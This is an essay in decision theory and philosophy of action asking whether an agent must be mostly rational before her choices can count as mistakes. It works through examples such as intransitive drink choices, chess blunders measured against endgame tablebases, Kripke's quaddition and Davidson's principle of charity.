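# Can an inconsistent agent make mistakes? Rationality as a condition for attributing error

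## What must be fixed before a choice can count as a mistake

In economics, decision theory and the philosophy of action, a mistake is a choice that departs from some standard, such as a task someone has set, a goal the person is pursuing, or a rule she accepts on reflection. To call a choice mistaken, an observer must know which standard applies. For most ordinary choices nobody has written one down, so observers usually infer it from the person's other choices. This is fairly easy when those choices are consistent. When they conflict, the observer can say that the person has a fixed goal and sometimes fails to achieve it. The observer can also say that she has no fixed goal, or a different one, and in either case she has not obviously done anything wrong. Economists and philosophers disagree about what justifies the first interpretation, and some philosophers hold that a creature must be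 rational most of the time before anything it does can count as an error.

Take an invented case. Anna, Ben and Clara each choose ten times between every two of tea, coffee and juice.

| | Tea or coffee | Coffee or juice | Tea or juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | tea 8, coffee 2 | coffee 8, juice 2 | tea 9, juice 1 |
| Ben | tea 8, coffee 2 | coffee 8, juice 2 | tea 2, juice 8 |
| Clara | tea 5, coffee 5 | coffee 5, juice 5 | tea 5, juice 5 |

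We can't tell from the table whether Anna made a mistake. She likes tea best, then coffee, then juice, and on five occasions out of thirty she took the drink she likes less. Those five choices look like mistakes, but she may have wanted a change.

Ben usually chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. If tea is his favourite, the eight times he chose juice over tea look like mistakes, but if juice is his favourite, the eight times he chose coffee over juice do. Three rankings fit his choices equally well, and each implies a different set of mistakes. No ranking fits Clara's choices better than any other. It would be odd to say she made fifteen mistakes, because she may not care which drink she gets.

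Records like Anna's are normal. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, noted that people who face the same pair repeatedly often switch between the options, even when their tastes have not changed systematically. He proposed to count one option as preferred to another when the person chooses it more than half the time. On that rule, Anna has a ranking, Ben's preferences form a circle, and Clara has essentially no preferences. The rule is convenient, but it settles the question at issue by definition, since it treats every minority choice as fluctuation. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, distinguish two meanings of "inconsistent". A person's choices can vary from one occasion to the next, or her preferences can be logically incompatible with the axioms of the standard theory. Anna's record shows only variation. Ben's seems to show incompatibility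 as well, though totals of this kind can mislead.

### Three descriptions of one record

An agent's objective here means whatever an observer takes her to be trying to achieve. A maximiser is an agent who, apart from errors, chooses the best available option by her objective.

On one description, Ben is a maximiser who errs. He has a ranking of the drinks, his choices are imperfect evidence of it, and a good enough analyst could recover it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2015) criticises this view and reports that economists commonly take it when behaviour departs from rational choice theory, treating the departures as mistakes and looking for the preferences underneath.

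A rival description is that Ben has no fixed objective, but even then he need not be acting at random. Tversky described an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. She picks the brighter of two candidates if their scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. If three candidates have scores of 120, 122 and 124, and six, four and two years of experience respectively, she picks the first over the second and the second over the third. But she picks the third over the first, because their scores differ by 4 points. She has followed her rule every time, yet no single ranking of the candidates would produce her choices.

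The person may also be maximising something other than what the observer assumes. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a man who receives the files of candidates A and B in an alphabetical pile and chooses A. An observer concludes that he thinks A is the better candidate, but he ignores what is in the files and takes the one on top. Clara could be a similar case, since someone who wanted an even mix of drinks would choose five of each.

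Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, asks whether an analyst can distinguish error around a single preference from the deliberate pursuit of several. Her model allows for both at once, with people imperfectly maximising a small number of preferences.

### Preference, utility and consistency

The choices themselves can settle some of this, and economists have worked out fairly exactly how much. Their result needs a few definitions.

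A preference is a comparison between options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the term, an agent prefers tea to coffee when she takes tea to be more desirable or more worthy of choice. Most philosophers think of preference this way, as a judgement that explains her choices. Many economists instead use the word for the pattern of choices itself, an approach known as revealed preference. The difference matters for attributing mistakes because a choice can conflict with the agent's judgement, but can hardly conflict with a preference that consists of her choices.

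A utility function assigns a number to each option, so that preferred options get higher numbers and options the agent is indifferent between get the same number. Only the order of the numbers matters for ranking drinks, so 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and juice give the same ranking as 100, 7 and 0.

Preferences are transitive if an agent who considers tea at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as juice, always considers tea at least as good as juice. They are complete if she can compare every pair of options. When the number of options is finite, a utility function can represent her preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive.

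Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that a person's choice stay the same when options she did not choose are removed from the menu. If she picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and juice, she must still pick tea when juice is unavailable. Write c(A) for her choice from menu A. If B is a smaller menu drawn from A, and c(A) is on B, then c(B) = c(A). Like transitivity, this is a consistency condition, a rule that choices must satisfy if one fixed ranking is to explain them.

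People do break consistency conditions. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, asked roughly 1,300 people online to choose between camera A, which had the better average rating, and camera B, which had more megapixels, and 48 per cent chose A. When they added camera C, which was worse than B on both counts, only 2 per cent chose it, but A's share fell to 30 per cent and B's rose from 52 to 68 per cent.

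A representation theorem connects such conditions to utility. It shows that if someone's choices meet the conditions, an observer can describe her as maximising some utility function, whether or not she has ever thought in those terms. Osborne and Rubinstein prove a version for a person who picks one option from each menu. An observer asks her to choose from the full menu and writes her choice at the top of a list. The observer then removes that option, asks again, writes the answer second, and continues until no options remain. For any menu, let m be the option on it that is highest on the list. She chose m when the menu was m plus everything below it on the list, and that menu includes every option on this one. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, she chooses m here too. She therefore always chooses whichever available option is highest on the list.

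The condition is demanding because only six of the 24 possible patterns of choice among three options (three answers for the full menu, times two for each of the three pairs) fit a ranking, one for each way of ordering the options. None of the six contains Ben's circle.

For the other eighteen, the theorem establishes only that no single ranking yields all the choices, not why. The person may have a ranking and have failed to follow it once, she may never have had one, or she may be ranking things that the analyst has not listed. Rubinstein and Salant infer that once the condition fails, an observer has no basis for concluding that the chosen option is always the preferred one. The method of inferring an objective from choices therefore fails in exactly the cases where one would most like to speak of error.

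An agent who meets the condition can still make mistakes. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a man who reliably picks whatever makes him least happy, perhaps because of a fault in his mental "operating system", and suppose that a perfect measure of happiness could register his desires. His choices are fully consistent, so a utility function can represent them, but it ranks his options in the reverse order of his real one.

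A circle like Ben's could cost him money, so one might argue that it must contain an error. Suppose he has a cup of tea and acts on his majority choices. He pays a dollar to swap the tea for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. He ends up with tea again, three dollars poorer. Economists call this a money pump. Osborne and Rubinstein leave readers to judge whether it is a good argument for consistency, and point out that it depends on the victim not noticing what is happening. Even someone who accepts the argument can't use it to tell which choice was faulty, because Ben could escape by reversing any of the three.

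### Things that resemble error

The simplest kind of error is a slip, in which someone has an aim but fails to carry it out. For example, Anna wants tea but presses the button for coffee. Several other things look like slips to an observer.

A false belief can lead an agent to a worse option even when she chooses competently. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe a person who has just seen a coin land heads three times. She picks a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. If the coin is fair, she gives up $2.50 on average. But she believes that tails is "due", and given that belief, her choice is a sensible way to pursue the money she wants.

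People also change their minds. Someone who drank tea all through May and coffee all through June, having gone off tea, contradicts herself only if her tastes had to stay put. Circumstances can shift faster than that. Regenwetter and colleagues tell of a dissertation adviser whose student offers her meeting places two at a time. She picks the alumni center over the library 20 times in 30, the library over the coffee shop 20 times in 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times in 30. Her totals go round in a circle, like Ben's. But she teaches in a different building on each of the three days they meet, and she always picks the nearer place, so on any given day her ranking is perfectly transitive. (Ben's circle is steeper, eight in ten against two in three, which makes this kind of explanation harder to apply to him.)

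Indifference may also fully explain Clara's choices. A person who likes two drinks equally still has to take one of them, and neither choice is a mistake. But this explanation should be used sparingly. Osborne and Rubinstein note that if a choice only has to be among the best options, rather than the single best, then any choices at all would fit an agent who is indifferent between everything.

A good choice can turn out badly by chance. One of Tversky's gambles gave an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, worth $1.83 on average, and another gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, worth $1.46. Someone who wants the highest average winnings and takes the $4.00 gamble has made no mistake if they win nothing. Chance can also produce a lopsided record. A person who chose between tea and coffee by tossing a fair coin would end up with eight or more of one drink out of ten about 11 per cent of the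 time, so Anna's eight teas and two coffees are, taken alone, weaker evidence of a preference than they look.

### The circle between objective and error

An observer can say that Anna pressed the wrong button only if they already know that she wanted tea. Errors are measured against an objective, but an observer usually has to infer that objective from the person's choices, some of which may be errors, so the reasoning is circular. To infer Ben's ranking, for example, the observer must know which of his choices to set aside, and that depends on his ranking.

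The complaint is an old one in economics. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* reports Sweezy's objection that Fisher's dictum, "each man acts as he desires", is circular because the only evidence for the desires is the acts. The paper answers that desire is part of the concept of action, so one may deduce particular desires from what people do. That may rescue the dictum, but it leaves hardly any room for mistakes, since whatever a person does counts as what she wanted to do. The economist Kirby Nielsen gives a modern version of the difficulty in Caltech's *Mistakes and Rethinking Behavioral Economics*. If you pick apples over oranges, economists infer that you prefer apples, and it "sounds crazy" for them to tell you afterwards that you made a mistake and like oranges more.

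Kőszegi and Rabin think an observer can separate a person's beliefs from her preferences with the help of an assumption. In the coin case, they assume that how much she likes money doesn't depend on how coins land, which few people would contest. Her bets then reveal her belief about the coin, and once the observer knows that belief, he can also infer her preferences in less obvious cases. They concede that a determined theorist could explain the same bets without any mistake, by supposing that she enjoys betting on tails after three heads. They prefer to attribute a mistake because that explanation yields general predictions in advance, whereas the theorist has to invent the enjoyment after the fact. That seems like good scientific practice, but the inference depends on the assumption about money, which did not come from her choices.

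Sen (1993) goes further in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, arguing that we cannot tell even whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. If he is right, Ben's circle is inconsistent only given some view of what Ben is after.

The standard for a mistake, then, has to come from something other than the record of choices. It could come from an external task, as when an examiner asks for the larger of two numbers and the candidate writes down the smaller. It could come from the agent's own preferences, if these are more than a summary of what she picks. Or it could come from her considered judgment. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) count a violation of a choice rule as a mistake when the person would not stand by the violation once she understood what the rule and her choices implied.

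## Mistakes judged by a standard outside the agent's preferences

An examiner's answer key lists the right answers in advance, so an observer can identify the wrong ones without inferring anything about the candidate's objective from their behaviour. This seems to suggest that a candidate can make a mistake in an exam without being rational or even having an objective.

Suppose someone flips a coin to fill in a true-or-false exam, writing "true" for heads and "false" for tails. On average, half the answers will be wrong. If there are 20 questions, the coin has about a 6 per cent chance of scoring 14 or more, so it will sometimes beat a weak student. Yet it would be strange to say that the coin had made any mistakes, because it wasn't trying to answer the questions and would have landed the same way whatever they were about.

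### Wrong results, malfunctions and errors

A wrong result is an outcome that does not match the standard, and anything can produce one. Only something with a job can malfunction, by failing to do that job. If a scanner reads the exam papers and records a clearly marked "true" as "false", it has malfunctioned. The coin has not malfunctioned, because a fair coin is supposed to land heads about half the time, and this one did. A coin with two heads would be defective, but it would score 14 if 14 of the 20 statements were true.

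An agent makes an error only if they attempt a task and fall short. A student who knows the answer but ticks the wrong box has made an error. A student who answers by tossing a coin is a harder case. If she knows nothing about the subject and wants as many marks as possible, tossing a coin is as good a method as any. Half her answers are wrong, but it is hard to identify a bad choice she made. If she knew half the answers and used the coin for those too, she chose her method badly.

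In *The Error Condition*, Fix gives a general reason why the coin can't make mistakes. He distinguishes capacities, which are potentials to do something, from vulnerabilities, which are potentials for something to happen to you. A person has a capacity to walk and a vulnerability to being blown up by a bomb. She can walk well or badly, but she can't be blown up well or badly. A rock has only vulnerabilities. It can't trip because it can't walk. Similarly, the coin can't get a question wrong because it can't answer questions.

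Fix also restricts capacities to living things, which would mean that a calculator or a chess program could malfunction but never err. He mostly treats this restriction as a matter of definition, and one can accept his claims about rocks and coins without accepting it.

### Chess endgames with a known answer

Chess offers a similar test with real people. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) chose chess because even experts sometimes make mistakes, millions of decisions have been recorded, and a computer could check whether each one was right.

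From any chess position, perfect play by both sides leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and this result is called the position's minimax value. In the study, a blunder is a move that makes the value worse for the player who makes it, for example by turning a forced win into a draw. Computers can't work out the value of most positions. But for positions with only a few pieces left, they have worked backwards from the ends of games and stored the result of every possible position in a table called a tablebase. The study used positions with six pieces or fewer.

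The games came from two databases, one with about 200 million amateur games from an internet chess server and another with about 1 million tournament games between the world's strongest players. Anderson and colleagues excluded positions in which the player to move was already losing, since no move could make those worse. This left 24.6 million moves by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

They measured the danger of a position by its blunder potential, β = b/n, where n is the number of legal moves and b is the number of those that are blunders. A player who chose moves at random would blunder at this rate.

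Real players do much better. In a simple model that roughly describes them, a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. Each of the b blunders has weight 1 and each of the n − b sound moves has weight c, so the chance of a blunder is b / (c(n − b) + b), or β / (c − (c − 1)β). The best-fitting c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. These values give the following blunder rates.

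| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Random mover | Amateurs (c = 15) | Top players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 38% | 8% |

The position affected the blunder rate more than the player's skill did. Among the amateurs, adding 0.2 to the blunder potential changed the blunder rate more than a 600-point difference in rating, although a player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200. Players rated 2700, who are among the best alive, blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. In a sample where half the moves were blunders, Anderson and colleagues correctly predicted whether a move was a blunder 73 per cent of the time from blunder potential alone, compared with 55 per cent from the two players' ratings and 53 per cent from the time left on the clock. A high rate of error is therefore weak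 evidence that someone is a poor reasoner, because she may just be facing harder decisions.

The researchers did not have to assume that the players were rational, but they did have to assume that the players were trying to get the best result available. A father who lets his daughter escape with a draw has blundered by the definition, but he did it on purpose. If he were trying to lose, the sound moves would be his errors, even though the tablebase would be the same.

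This problem came up in the study itself, where stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones in a few common positions. Anderson and colleagues considered whether the stronger players were deliberately giving something up to get a better final result. In the examples they examined, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so throwing away the win could not have helped. Some players may not have cared about winning, but there can't have been many. If most had been indifferent to the result, they would have blundered about as often as the random mover, and players who wanted to lose would have blundered even more. This evidence concerns the players as a group, so it can't show whether a particular player intended a particular move.

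Even when every player is trying to win, mistakes can be judged by more than one standard. Two moves may both lead to a draw with perfect play, though one is much harder for the opponent to answer. Anderson and colleagues note that choosing the easier one could count as a kind of blunder, but they keep to the stricter definition. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares players with a chess engine of similar strength instead of with perfect play, to find departures from what a player of limited ability would do. An error by the tablebase need not be an error by this benchmark if only a computer could find the flaw.

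### Addition and quaddition

Chess players agree on what counts as winning, but in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asked how anyone can tell which rule a person is following in the first place.

Suppose a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He claims that in the past she used "plus" to mean a different operation, which Kripke calls quaddition. The quaddition of two numbers is their ordinary sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Her earlier sums therefore fit quaddition as well as addition. If she meant quaddition, 125 is a mistake.

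Nobody believes the sceptic, but Kripke's challenge is to find the fact about her that makes him wrong. Her past answers can't be that fact, since they fit both rules. Kripke rejects the obvious suggestion that she meant addition because she was disposed to answer 125 all along, and he gives two reasons. Her dispositions are finite, while addition covers numbers too long for her to read in a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and if what a person means is whatever she would answer, she can never answer wrongly.

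A hypothetical pupil shows how much this second objection matters. Three of her answers are marked below, first by ordinary addition and then by a rule that adds each column without carrying.

| Sum | Her answer | Ordinary addition | Never carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 34 | 55 | right | right |
| 27 + 15 | 32 | wrong | right |
| 43 + 19 | 62 | right | wrong |

If she is adding, she forgot to carry once. If she is following the other rule, she carried once when she shouldn't have. If her rule is to carry only when the first number is above 40, she made no mistakes. Her teacher might reply that her rule is the one she would follow if she were never tired or distracted. But the teacher can't tell whether tiredness is causing errors or preventing them without already knowing which rule she is trying to follow. The same difficulty arose with Ben's circle of drinks, even though arithmetic,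 unlike taste, has right answers.

Kripke makes a similar point about machines. A calculator that gives 5 for 68 + 57 has malfunctioned if its designer meant it to add, but it works correctly if he meant it to quadd. Its wiring doesn't settle which he meant. If that is right, we can't explain a person's errors by comparing them with a machine's malfunctions, because the malfunctions depend on what some person intended. Fix's appeal to capacities doesn't answer the sceptic either. Fix points out that, given 36 and 18, the right answer is 54 if you are adding and 2 if you are dividing, but the sceptic wants to know what makes it true that you are adding.

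Kripke's own answer is that nothing about the woman taken alone makes it true that she is adding. Her community treats her as adding if her answers agree with everyone else's often enough, and it corrects her when they don't. If her answers are bizarre enough, she no longer counts as adding at all, even badly. So to make a mistake in addition, a person must get most sums right, or at least right by her community's standards. Many philosophers reject this account, partly because a whole community could surely get a sum wrong. The account also covers only one skill, so a person could meet its condition while being irrational about everything else.

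### Slips and the intentions behind them

Outside exams and games, the standard often comes from what the person set out to do. In *Agency and Mistakes*, Amaya distinguishes two kinds of standard. Behaviour must meet the first kind, which he calls constitutive, to count as action, and an action must meet the second kind to succeed. At a minimum, an action succeeds if it satisfies the intention behind it. Mistakes meet the constitutive standards but not the standards for success.

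The reverse can also happen. Donald Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows he could do so by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens by itself. He gets what he wanted, but he didn't let go on purpose.

Philosophers have mostly written about mistakes that start in a belief or a desire, such as boarding a plane to London, Ontario, thinking it is going to England. Amaya is more interested in what he calls performance mistakes, in which the beliefs and desires are fine and the person still does the wrong thing. Suppose you decide in the morning to have a milkshake for lunch. At noon you leave the office thinking about the paper you are writing, and habit takes you to your usual salad bar. You remember the milkshake only after you finish eating. You didn't change your mind, and you had no false beliefs about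 where to get a milkshake.

Some people would deny that this was a mistake in acting. Freud might have looked for a hidden motive, which would mean that at some level you got what you wanted. Amaya replies that such explanations tend to be invented after the event. You could have had a sudden desire for salad, but you go to the salad bar nearly every day, and habits take over when people are thinking about something else. Habit explains your lunch, and there is no other evidence that you wanted salad. This is a good answer to anyone who defends an agent's consistency by attributing a new objective to her every time she slips.

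The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the opposite view and called slips "either malfunctions or outcomes of misdesign", which would put them in the same class as the scanner's misreading of the exam paper. But the trip to the salad bar was unlike a twitch, because you crossed roads, ordered and paid, all of which made sense for someone having lunch there. To count it as action, Amaya has to accept, and openly does, that habits can meet the constitutive standards in a different way from choices based on current beliefs and desires. On his view, an action has to be a somewhat rational response to the situation, though not necessarily the most rational one.

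Lampus (2022), in *Actions, Mistakes, and Rule Following*, argues that a mistake can occur only within an intentional action. If John types "s" instead of "a", he is still typing on purpose. If he mistakenly hits the accelerator at a red light, he still meant to move his foot. In Lampus's account, an action is mistaken when it is of the type the agent intended but includes something she did not intend. The coin therefore cannot make a mistake, because it has no intentions.

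The account has trouble with omissions. A man who sleeps through his alarm and misses an exam seems to have made a mistake, but he did nothing that morning that could be the intended type of action. Setting the alarm the evening before could be that action, but he may have done it perfectly. Where the account does apply, it requires very little rationality. For each mistake, there must be one thing that the agent did intentionally, which doesn't imply that most of what she does is reasonable.

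### Must an agent be able to break a rule?

Philosophers also debate whether a standard applies to someone who could never fail it. Many accept the error constraint, which Lavin (2004) discusses in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*. According to this constraint, a principle governs an agent only if the agent can violate it. It reflects a difference between rules for conduct and laws of nature. Fix observes that a fruit that fell too fast would disprove a supposed law of gravity, but a driver on the wrong side of Route 66 does not disprove American traffic law. Garcia Carpintero finds the same idea in Kevin Mulligan's work on rules, which holds that people must be able to break the rules that govern them.

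Lavin distinguishes several readings of "can violate". Take the principle that you should do what is needed to achieve your aims.

- On the logical reading, it is enough that some kind of action would break the principle, whether or not you could ever perform it.
- On the weak imperatival reading, you yourself must be able to break it, but the cause may be a false belief. Catching the wrong bus because you misread the timetable would do.
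- On the strong imperatival reading, you must be able to break it through a fault in acting itself, with nothing wrong in your beliefs. J. L. Austin's soldier, who hears "Right turn", knows his right from his left and still turns left, would qualify.

Lavin accepts only the logical reading. His main target is Christine Korsgaard, who writes that "there is no normativity if you cannot go wrong". Both are sympathetic to constitutivism, the view that the standards for action follow from what it is to act. Lavin argues that this view does not fit the imperatival readings. If being an agent consists partly in being able to follow a principle, one can see why agents are committed to following it, but that commitment disappears if being an agent consists equally in being able to break it. He also thinks that perfect rationality must be possible, meaning a state of will that a person might not have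 had but that reliably leads only to correct action. A person in that state could not go wrong, yet the principles of reason would surely still apply to her.

Fix agrees that following and breaking a principle can't be two abilities of equal standing. If agents had both, the rule for action would amount to either "do A or don't", which nobody can break, or "do A and don't", which nobody can follow. He thinks this also counts against the logical reading, which treats breaking a rule as something that some possible agent is able to do. He borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's remark that being able to spell is a competence, while being liable to misspell is not. Anyone who can spell can misspell, but they didn't learn misspelling as a separate skill. If error is a liability that comes with an ability, Fix says, one can accept the strong reading after all, on which a principle governs your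 actions only if a practical error, one that doesn't come from a mistaken belief, can happen in them.

Fix replies that even a perfectly rational agent can fail, because she doesn't fully control the world. He imagines a master builder of sandcastles who works further up the beach than the sea has ever come. An undiscovered underwater volcano erupts, and the wave destroys the castle. Fix counts this as an error from an external cause. But the builder chose well at every point, and most people would say she was unlucky, as they would of someone who took the better gamble and lost. Fix can keep the strong reading for perfect agents only by using "error" broadly enough to include bad luck. If an error has to be a faulty choice, Lavin's objection still stands, and a principle can govern someone who will never break it.

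Constitutivists face a further difficulty. If standards come from what it is to be an agent, someone who violates them may seem not to be an agent at all, and so not open to criticism. Philosophers call this the Problem of Bad Action. Lindeman thinks a more serious threat comes from what she calls the Threshold Commitment, the assumption that anything governed by the standards of its kind must meet them to some minimal degree. A requirement that agents be at least somewhat rational is one such threshold. She urges constitutivists to give up this assumption. If they can, even someone who falls below the threshold may still be an agent, and her failures may still be errors.

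### The perfect agent and the random one

A perfectly rational agent makes no errors because the standard applies to her and she always meets it. If she did choose badly, that would be an error. The coin makes no errors either, even though it often produces wrong answers, because the standard does not apply to it. For the same reason, it would get no credit for a perfect score.

Acting randomly in a single task does not put someone in the coin's position. A beginner at chess who badly wants to win but has no idea how might blunder as often as a program that picks legal moves at random, and no analysis of the moves could then tell them apart. Her blunders are still mistakes, because she is trying to win. She also does other things as she intends, such as sitting down at the board, waiting for her turn and picking up her own pieces. Someone who behaved at random in everything would give an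 observer no reason to think that she was playing chess, or trying to do anything else. Davidson went further and argued that nobody can have intentions unless most of what they think and do is rational.

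## The argument that error presupposes a mostly rational agent

Davidson, an American philosopher (1917–2003), came to this view by asking how anyone finds out what another person believes and wants. Suppose Anna presses the button for coffee and an observer calls it a slip. The observer assumes that she wants tea, and also that she believes that a different button gives tea, that the machine works, and that one uses it by pressing buttons. Davidson's argument concerns beliefs, desires and intentions, which philosophers call attitudes, and runs roughly as follows.

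1. An error is a departure from attitudes that the agent has.
2. An observer attributes attitudes to an agent by finding a set of them that fits what she does and says.
3. No set will fit unless the attitudes mostly cohere with one another and mostly guide her behaviour.
4. So an observer can attribute an error to her only if most of what she thinks and does is rational.
5. So if most of what she thinks and does is not rational, she has no attitudes to depart from and cannot err.

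Step 2 concerns sets of attitudes because no single attitude shows up in behaviour by itself. If you ask a man whether there is life on Mars and he says "yes", he probably believes there is, but this follows only if he understands English, heard the question and meant to answer it. Each of these conditions involves further attitudes. Davidson thought that however many conditions we added, we would always need another that mentioned the man's mind.

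Davidson's example of Ada illustrates step 3. Ada presses 7, 2, 9 and the cube root key on her calculator because she wants the cube root of 729. An observer can infer her aim from the keys only by assuming that she presses the ones she thinks will achieve it. Now suppose she presses 7, 2, 8, sighs, clears the display and starts again. We can call the 8 a slip because the sigh, the clearing and the fresh start make sense for someone who wanted to enter 729. If they had nothing to do with anything she wanted, we could not call the 8 a slip.

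The principle of charity is the assumption that people are mostly consistent and mostly right. Davidson took it over from W. V. Quine, who used it in his account of translation. A visitor who hears people say "mava" whenever it rains might conclude that the word means rain. The evidence would fit equally well if "mava" meant sunshine and the speakers were always wrong about the weather, so she has to assume that they usually know when it is raining. She can then identify a mistake, for instance when someone hears a garden hose and says "mava". Davidson wrote that "too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about", and he denied that this kind of charity was optional.

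### From what observers can tell to what is there

The argument moves from what an observer can find out (step 4) to what there is to find (step 5), and the second doesn't usually follow from the first. Nobody can find out how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died, but he had some number of them. Davidson needs a reason to think that facts about attitudes, unlike facts about hairs, must be discoverable by an observer.

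His reason is that an attitude gets its content from its connections with other attitudes. Suppose someone supposedly believes that she is choosing an apple, but she doesn't think that apples are fruit, that they grow on trees or that people eat them. She can't tell them from pears or stones, and she would act the same way if she thought she was choosing a brick. Nothing about her, then, makes her supposed belief a belief about apples.

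This is convincing, but it doesn't establish step 5. Suppose nerve damage scrambles every movement a woman makes, including her speech. An observer sees only random behaviour, yet she may still want tea, believe it is in the kitchen, and be furious that her legs won't take her there. Davidson could answer that it is enough that her attitudes would guide her behaviour if her nerves healed. But then he has to weaken step 3, because her actual behaviour no longer needs to be orderly. Now suppose the damage scrambles her attitudes too, so that her beliefs lead to no conclusions and her plans have no relation to her wants. Healing her nerves would then reveal no aim, and it does seem right that she has nothing to get wrong.

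The apple example also involves only one small group of beliefs. A person can think clearly about apples while being hopelessly confused about money. Each attitude may require some related ones, but it doesn't follow that most of her attitudes must be rational.

Some philosophers defend the move to step 5 by imagining an observer who knows every physical fact about the woman, including the state of her brain, and can work out all her attitudes from those facts alone. If this observer found no attitudes, the woman would have none. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute this defence in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. They associate one of its most compelling versions, which uses decision theory to work out what a person believes and wants, with Davidson and David Lewis.

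### Recovering beliefs and desires from bets

Davidson had tried to do this with real people in the 1950s, when he and Patrick Suppes, a fellow philosopher at Stanford, ran experiments on gambling. In *Memories of Donald Davidson*, Suppes writes that he has tended to assume their three or four years of work on probability, utility and decisions influenced Davidson's later ideas about belief, desire and meaning.

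A person's bets depend both on how likely she thinks the outcomes are and on how much she wants them, so it is hard to infer either from her bets alone. Suppose a woman is indifferent between $4 for certain and a bet that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. If she thinks the coin is fair, $4 is worth half as much to her as $10. But if every dollar is worth the same to her, she must think heads has only a 40 per cent chance. In experiments with this sort of bet, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee took the probabilities for granted and calculated what money was worth to their subjects, while others took the value of money for granted and calculated the probabilities.

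The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a solution in 1926, and Davidson and Suppes adopted it. Lee (2010) describes their method in detail in *Reclaiming Davidson’s Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*. The method starts with two gambles on an event E that offer the same prizes but swap which one is won if E happens.

| | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| E happens | $11 | $0 |
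| E does not happen | $0 | $11 |

Let p be the probability the woman gives to E, and let u be her utility for each prize. If she is indifferent between the gambles, they have the same expected utility:

p·u($11) + (1 − p)·u($0) = p·u($0) + (1 − p)·u($11)

This simplifies to (2p − 1)(u($11) − u($0)) = 0. She would rather have $11 than nothing, so p must be ½. The experimenter now knows one of her beliefs without assuming anything about how much she values $11.

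The experimenter can now use this event to measure her utilities. The scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale, so let $0 have utility 0 and $11 have utility 1. Suppose she is also indifferent between Gamble 1 and getting $4 for certain. Gamble 1 has utility ½, so $4 does too. If she is indifferent between getting $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $4 if E happens and nothing otherwise, $2 has utility ¼.

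We can use these utilities to infer more of her beliefs. If she is indifferent between $2 for certain and a bet that pays $11 if it snows tomorrow, she gives snow a probability of ¼.

The method works only if she always chooses the gamble with the higher expected utility, money is worth the same to her from one bet to the next, and her preferences are transitive. It also can't detect slips, so if she misread the offer of $4, the experimenter would record her mistake as a fact about what $4 is worth to her. Davidson saw that even one result presupposes a strong theory of her choices in general. Ramsey's event has to leave her indifferent whichever two prizes are at stake, so the method can't be used to show that she thinks snow more likely than hail unless that theory is true of her.

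In 1957 Davidson and Suppes still treated these assumptions as open to test. According to Lee, they wrote in a book with the psychologist Sidney Siegel that if the predictions failed, the experimenter would have to revise either the model or the way of applying it to behaviour.

### Inconsistencies that faded

Davidson later ran an experiment with Merrill Carlsmith. They asked people to choose between every pair in a small set of options, then repeated the choices in later sessions. The options were too complicated for people to remember their earlier choices, and nobody received any winnings until the end, so the participants had no results to learn from. The experimenters checked each person's choices in each session for circles like Ben's.

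People became steadily more consistent, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent. Davidson concluded that merely making choices changes later choices, which is a problem for any theory that treats preferences as fixed. He was more surprised to find almost no inconsistencies when he combined all the sessions and took each person's real preference in a pair to be the option she chose most often. People seemed to have started with consistent values and become better at acting on them. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

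The combined totals are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose someone chose erratically in the first two sessions and consistently in the last four. The last four sessions would decide every majority, even if she had no preferences at first and formed them along the way. A better test would be to check whether the erratic choices in the first two sessions already leaned towards the ranking that emerged later.

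Davidson thought the experiment showed how easily an observer can find a consistent pattern in choices, and he suggested that we may dismiss the choices that don't fit as failures of perception or execution. He argued that anyone who attributes preferences at all is committed to finding a large degree of consistency.

This works well for Anna, whose five odd choices are easy to treat as slips. Ben is a harder case, because the three rankings that fit his choices best each match only 18 of the 30. Davidson accepted that several interpretations of a person may be about equally good, with no objective grounds for choosing between them. If that is true of Ben, he makes mistakes, but no particular choice is definitely a mistake. An observer might reasonably say instead that he has no ranking.

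### Preference and length

Davidson defended his position by comparing preferences with lengths. If rod a is longer than rod b, and b is longer than c, then a must be longer than c, or no set of numbers could record their lengths. Suppose we compare rods by laying them side by side and find that a sticks out past b, b past c, and c past a. We could give up the transitivity of "longer than", but then it's unclear what length would be. We could reject the test, but then it's unclear what we meant by calling one rod longer. Or we could decide that the rods aren't rigid.

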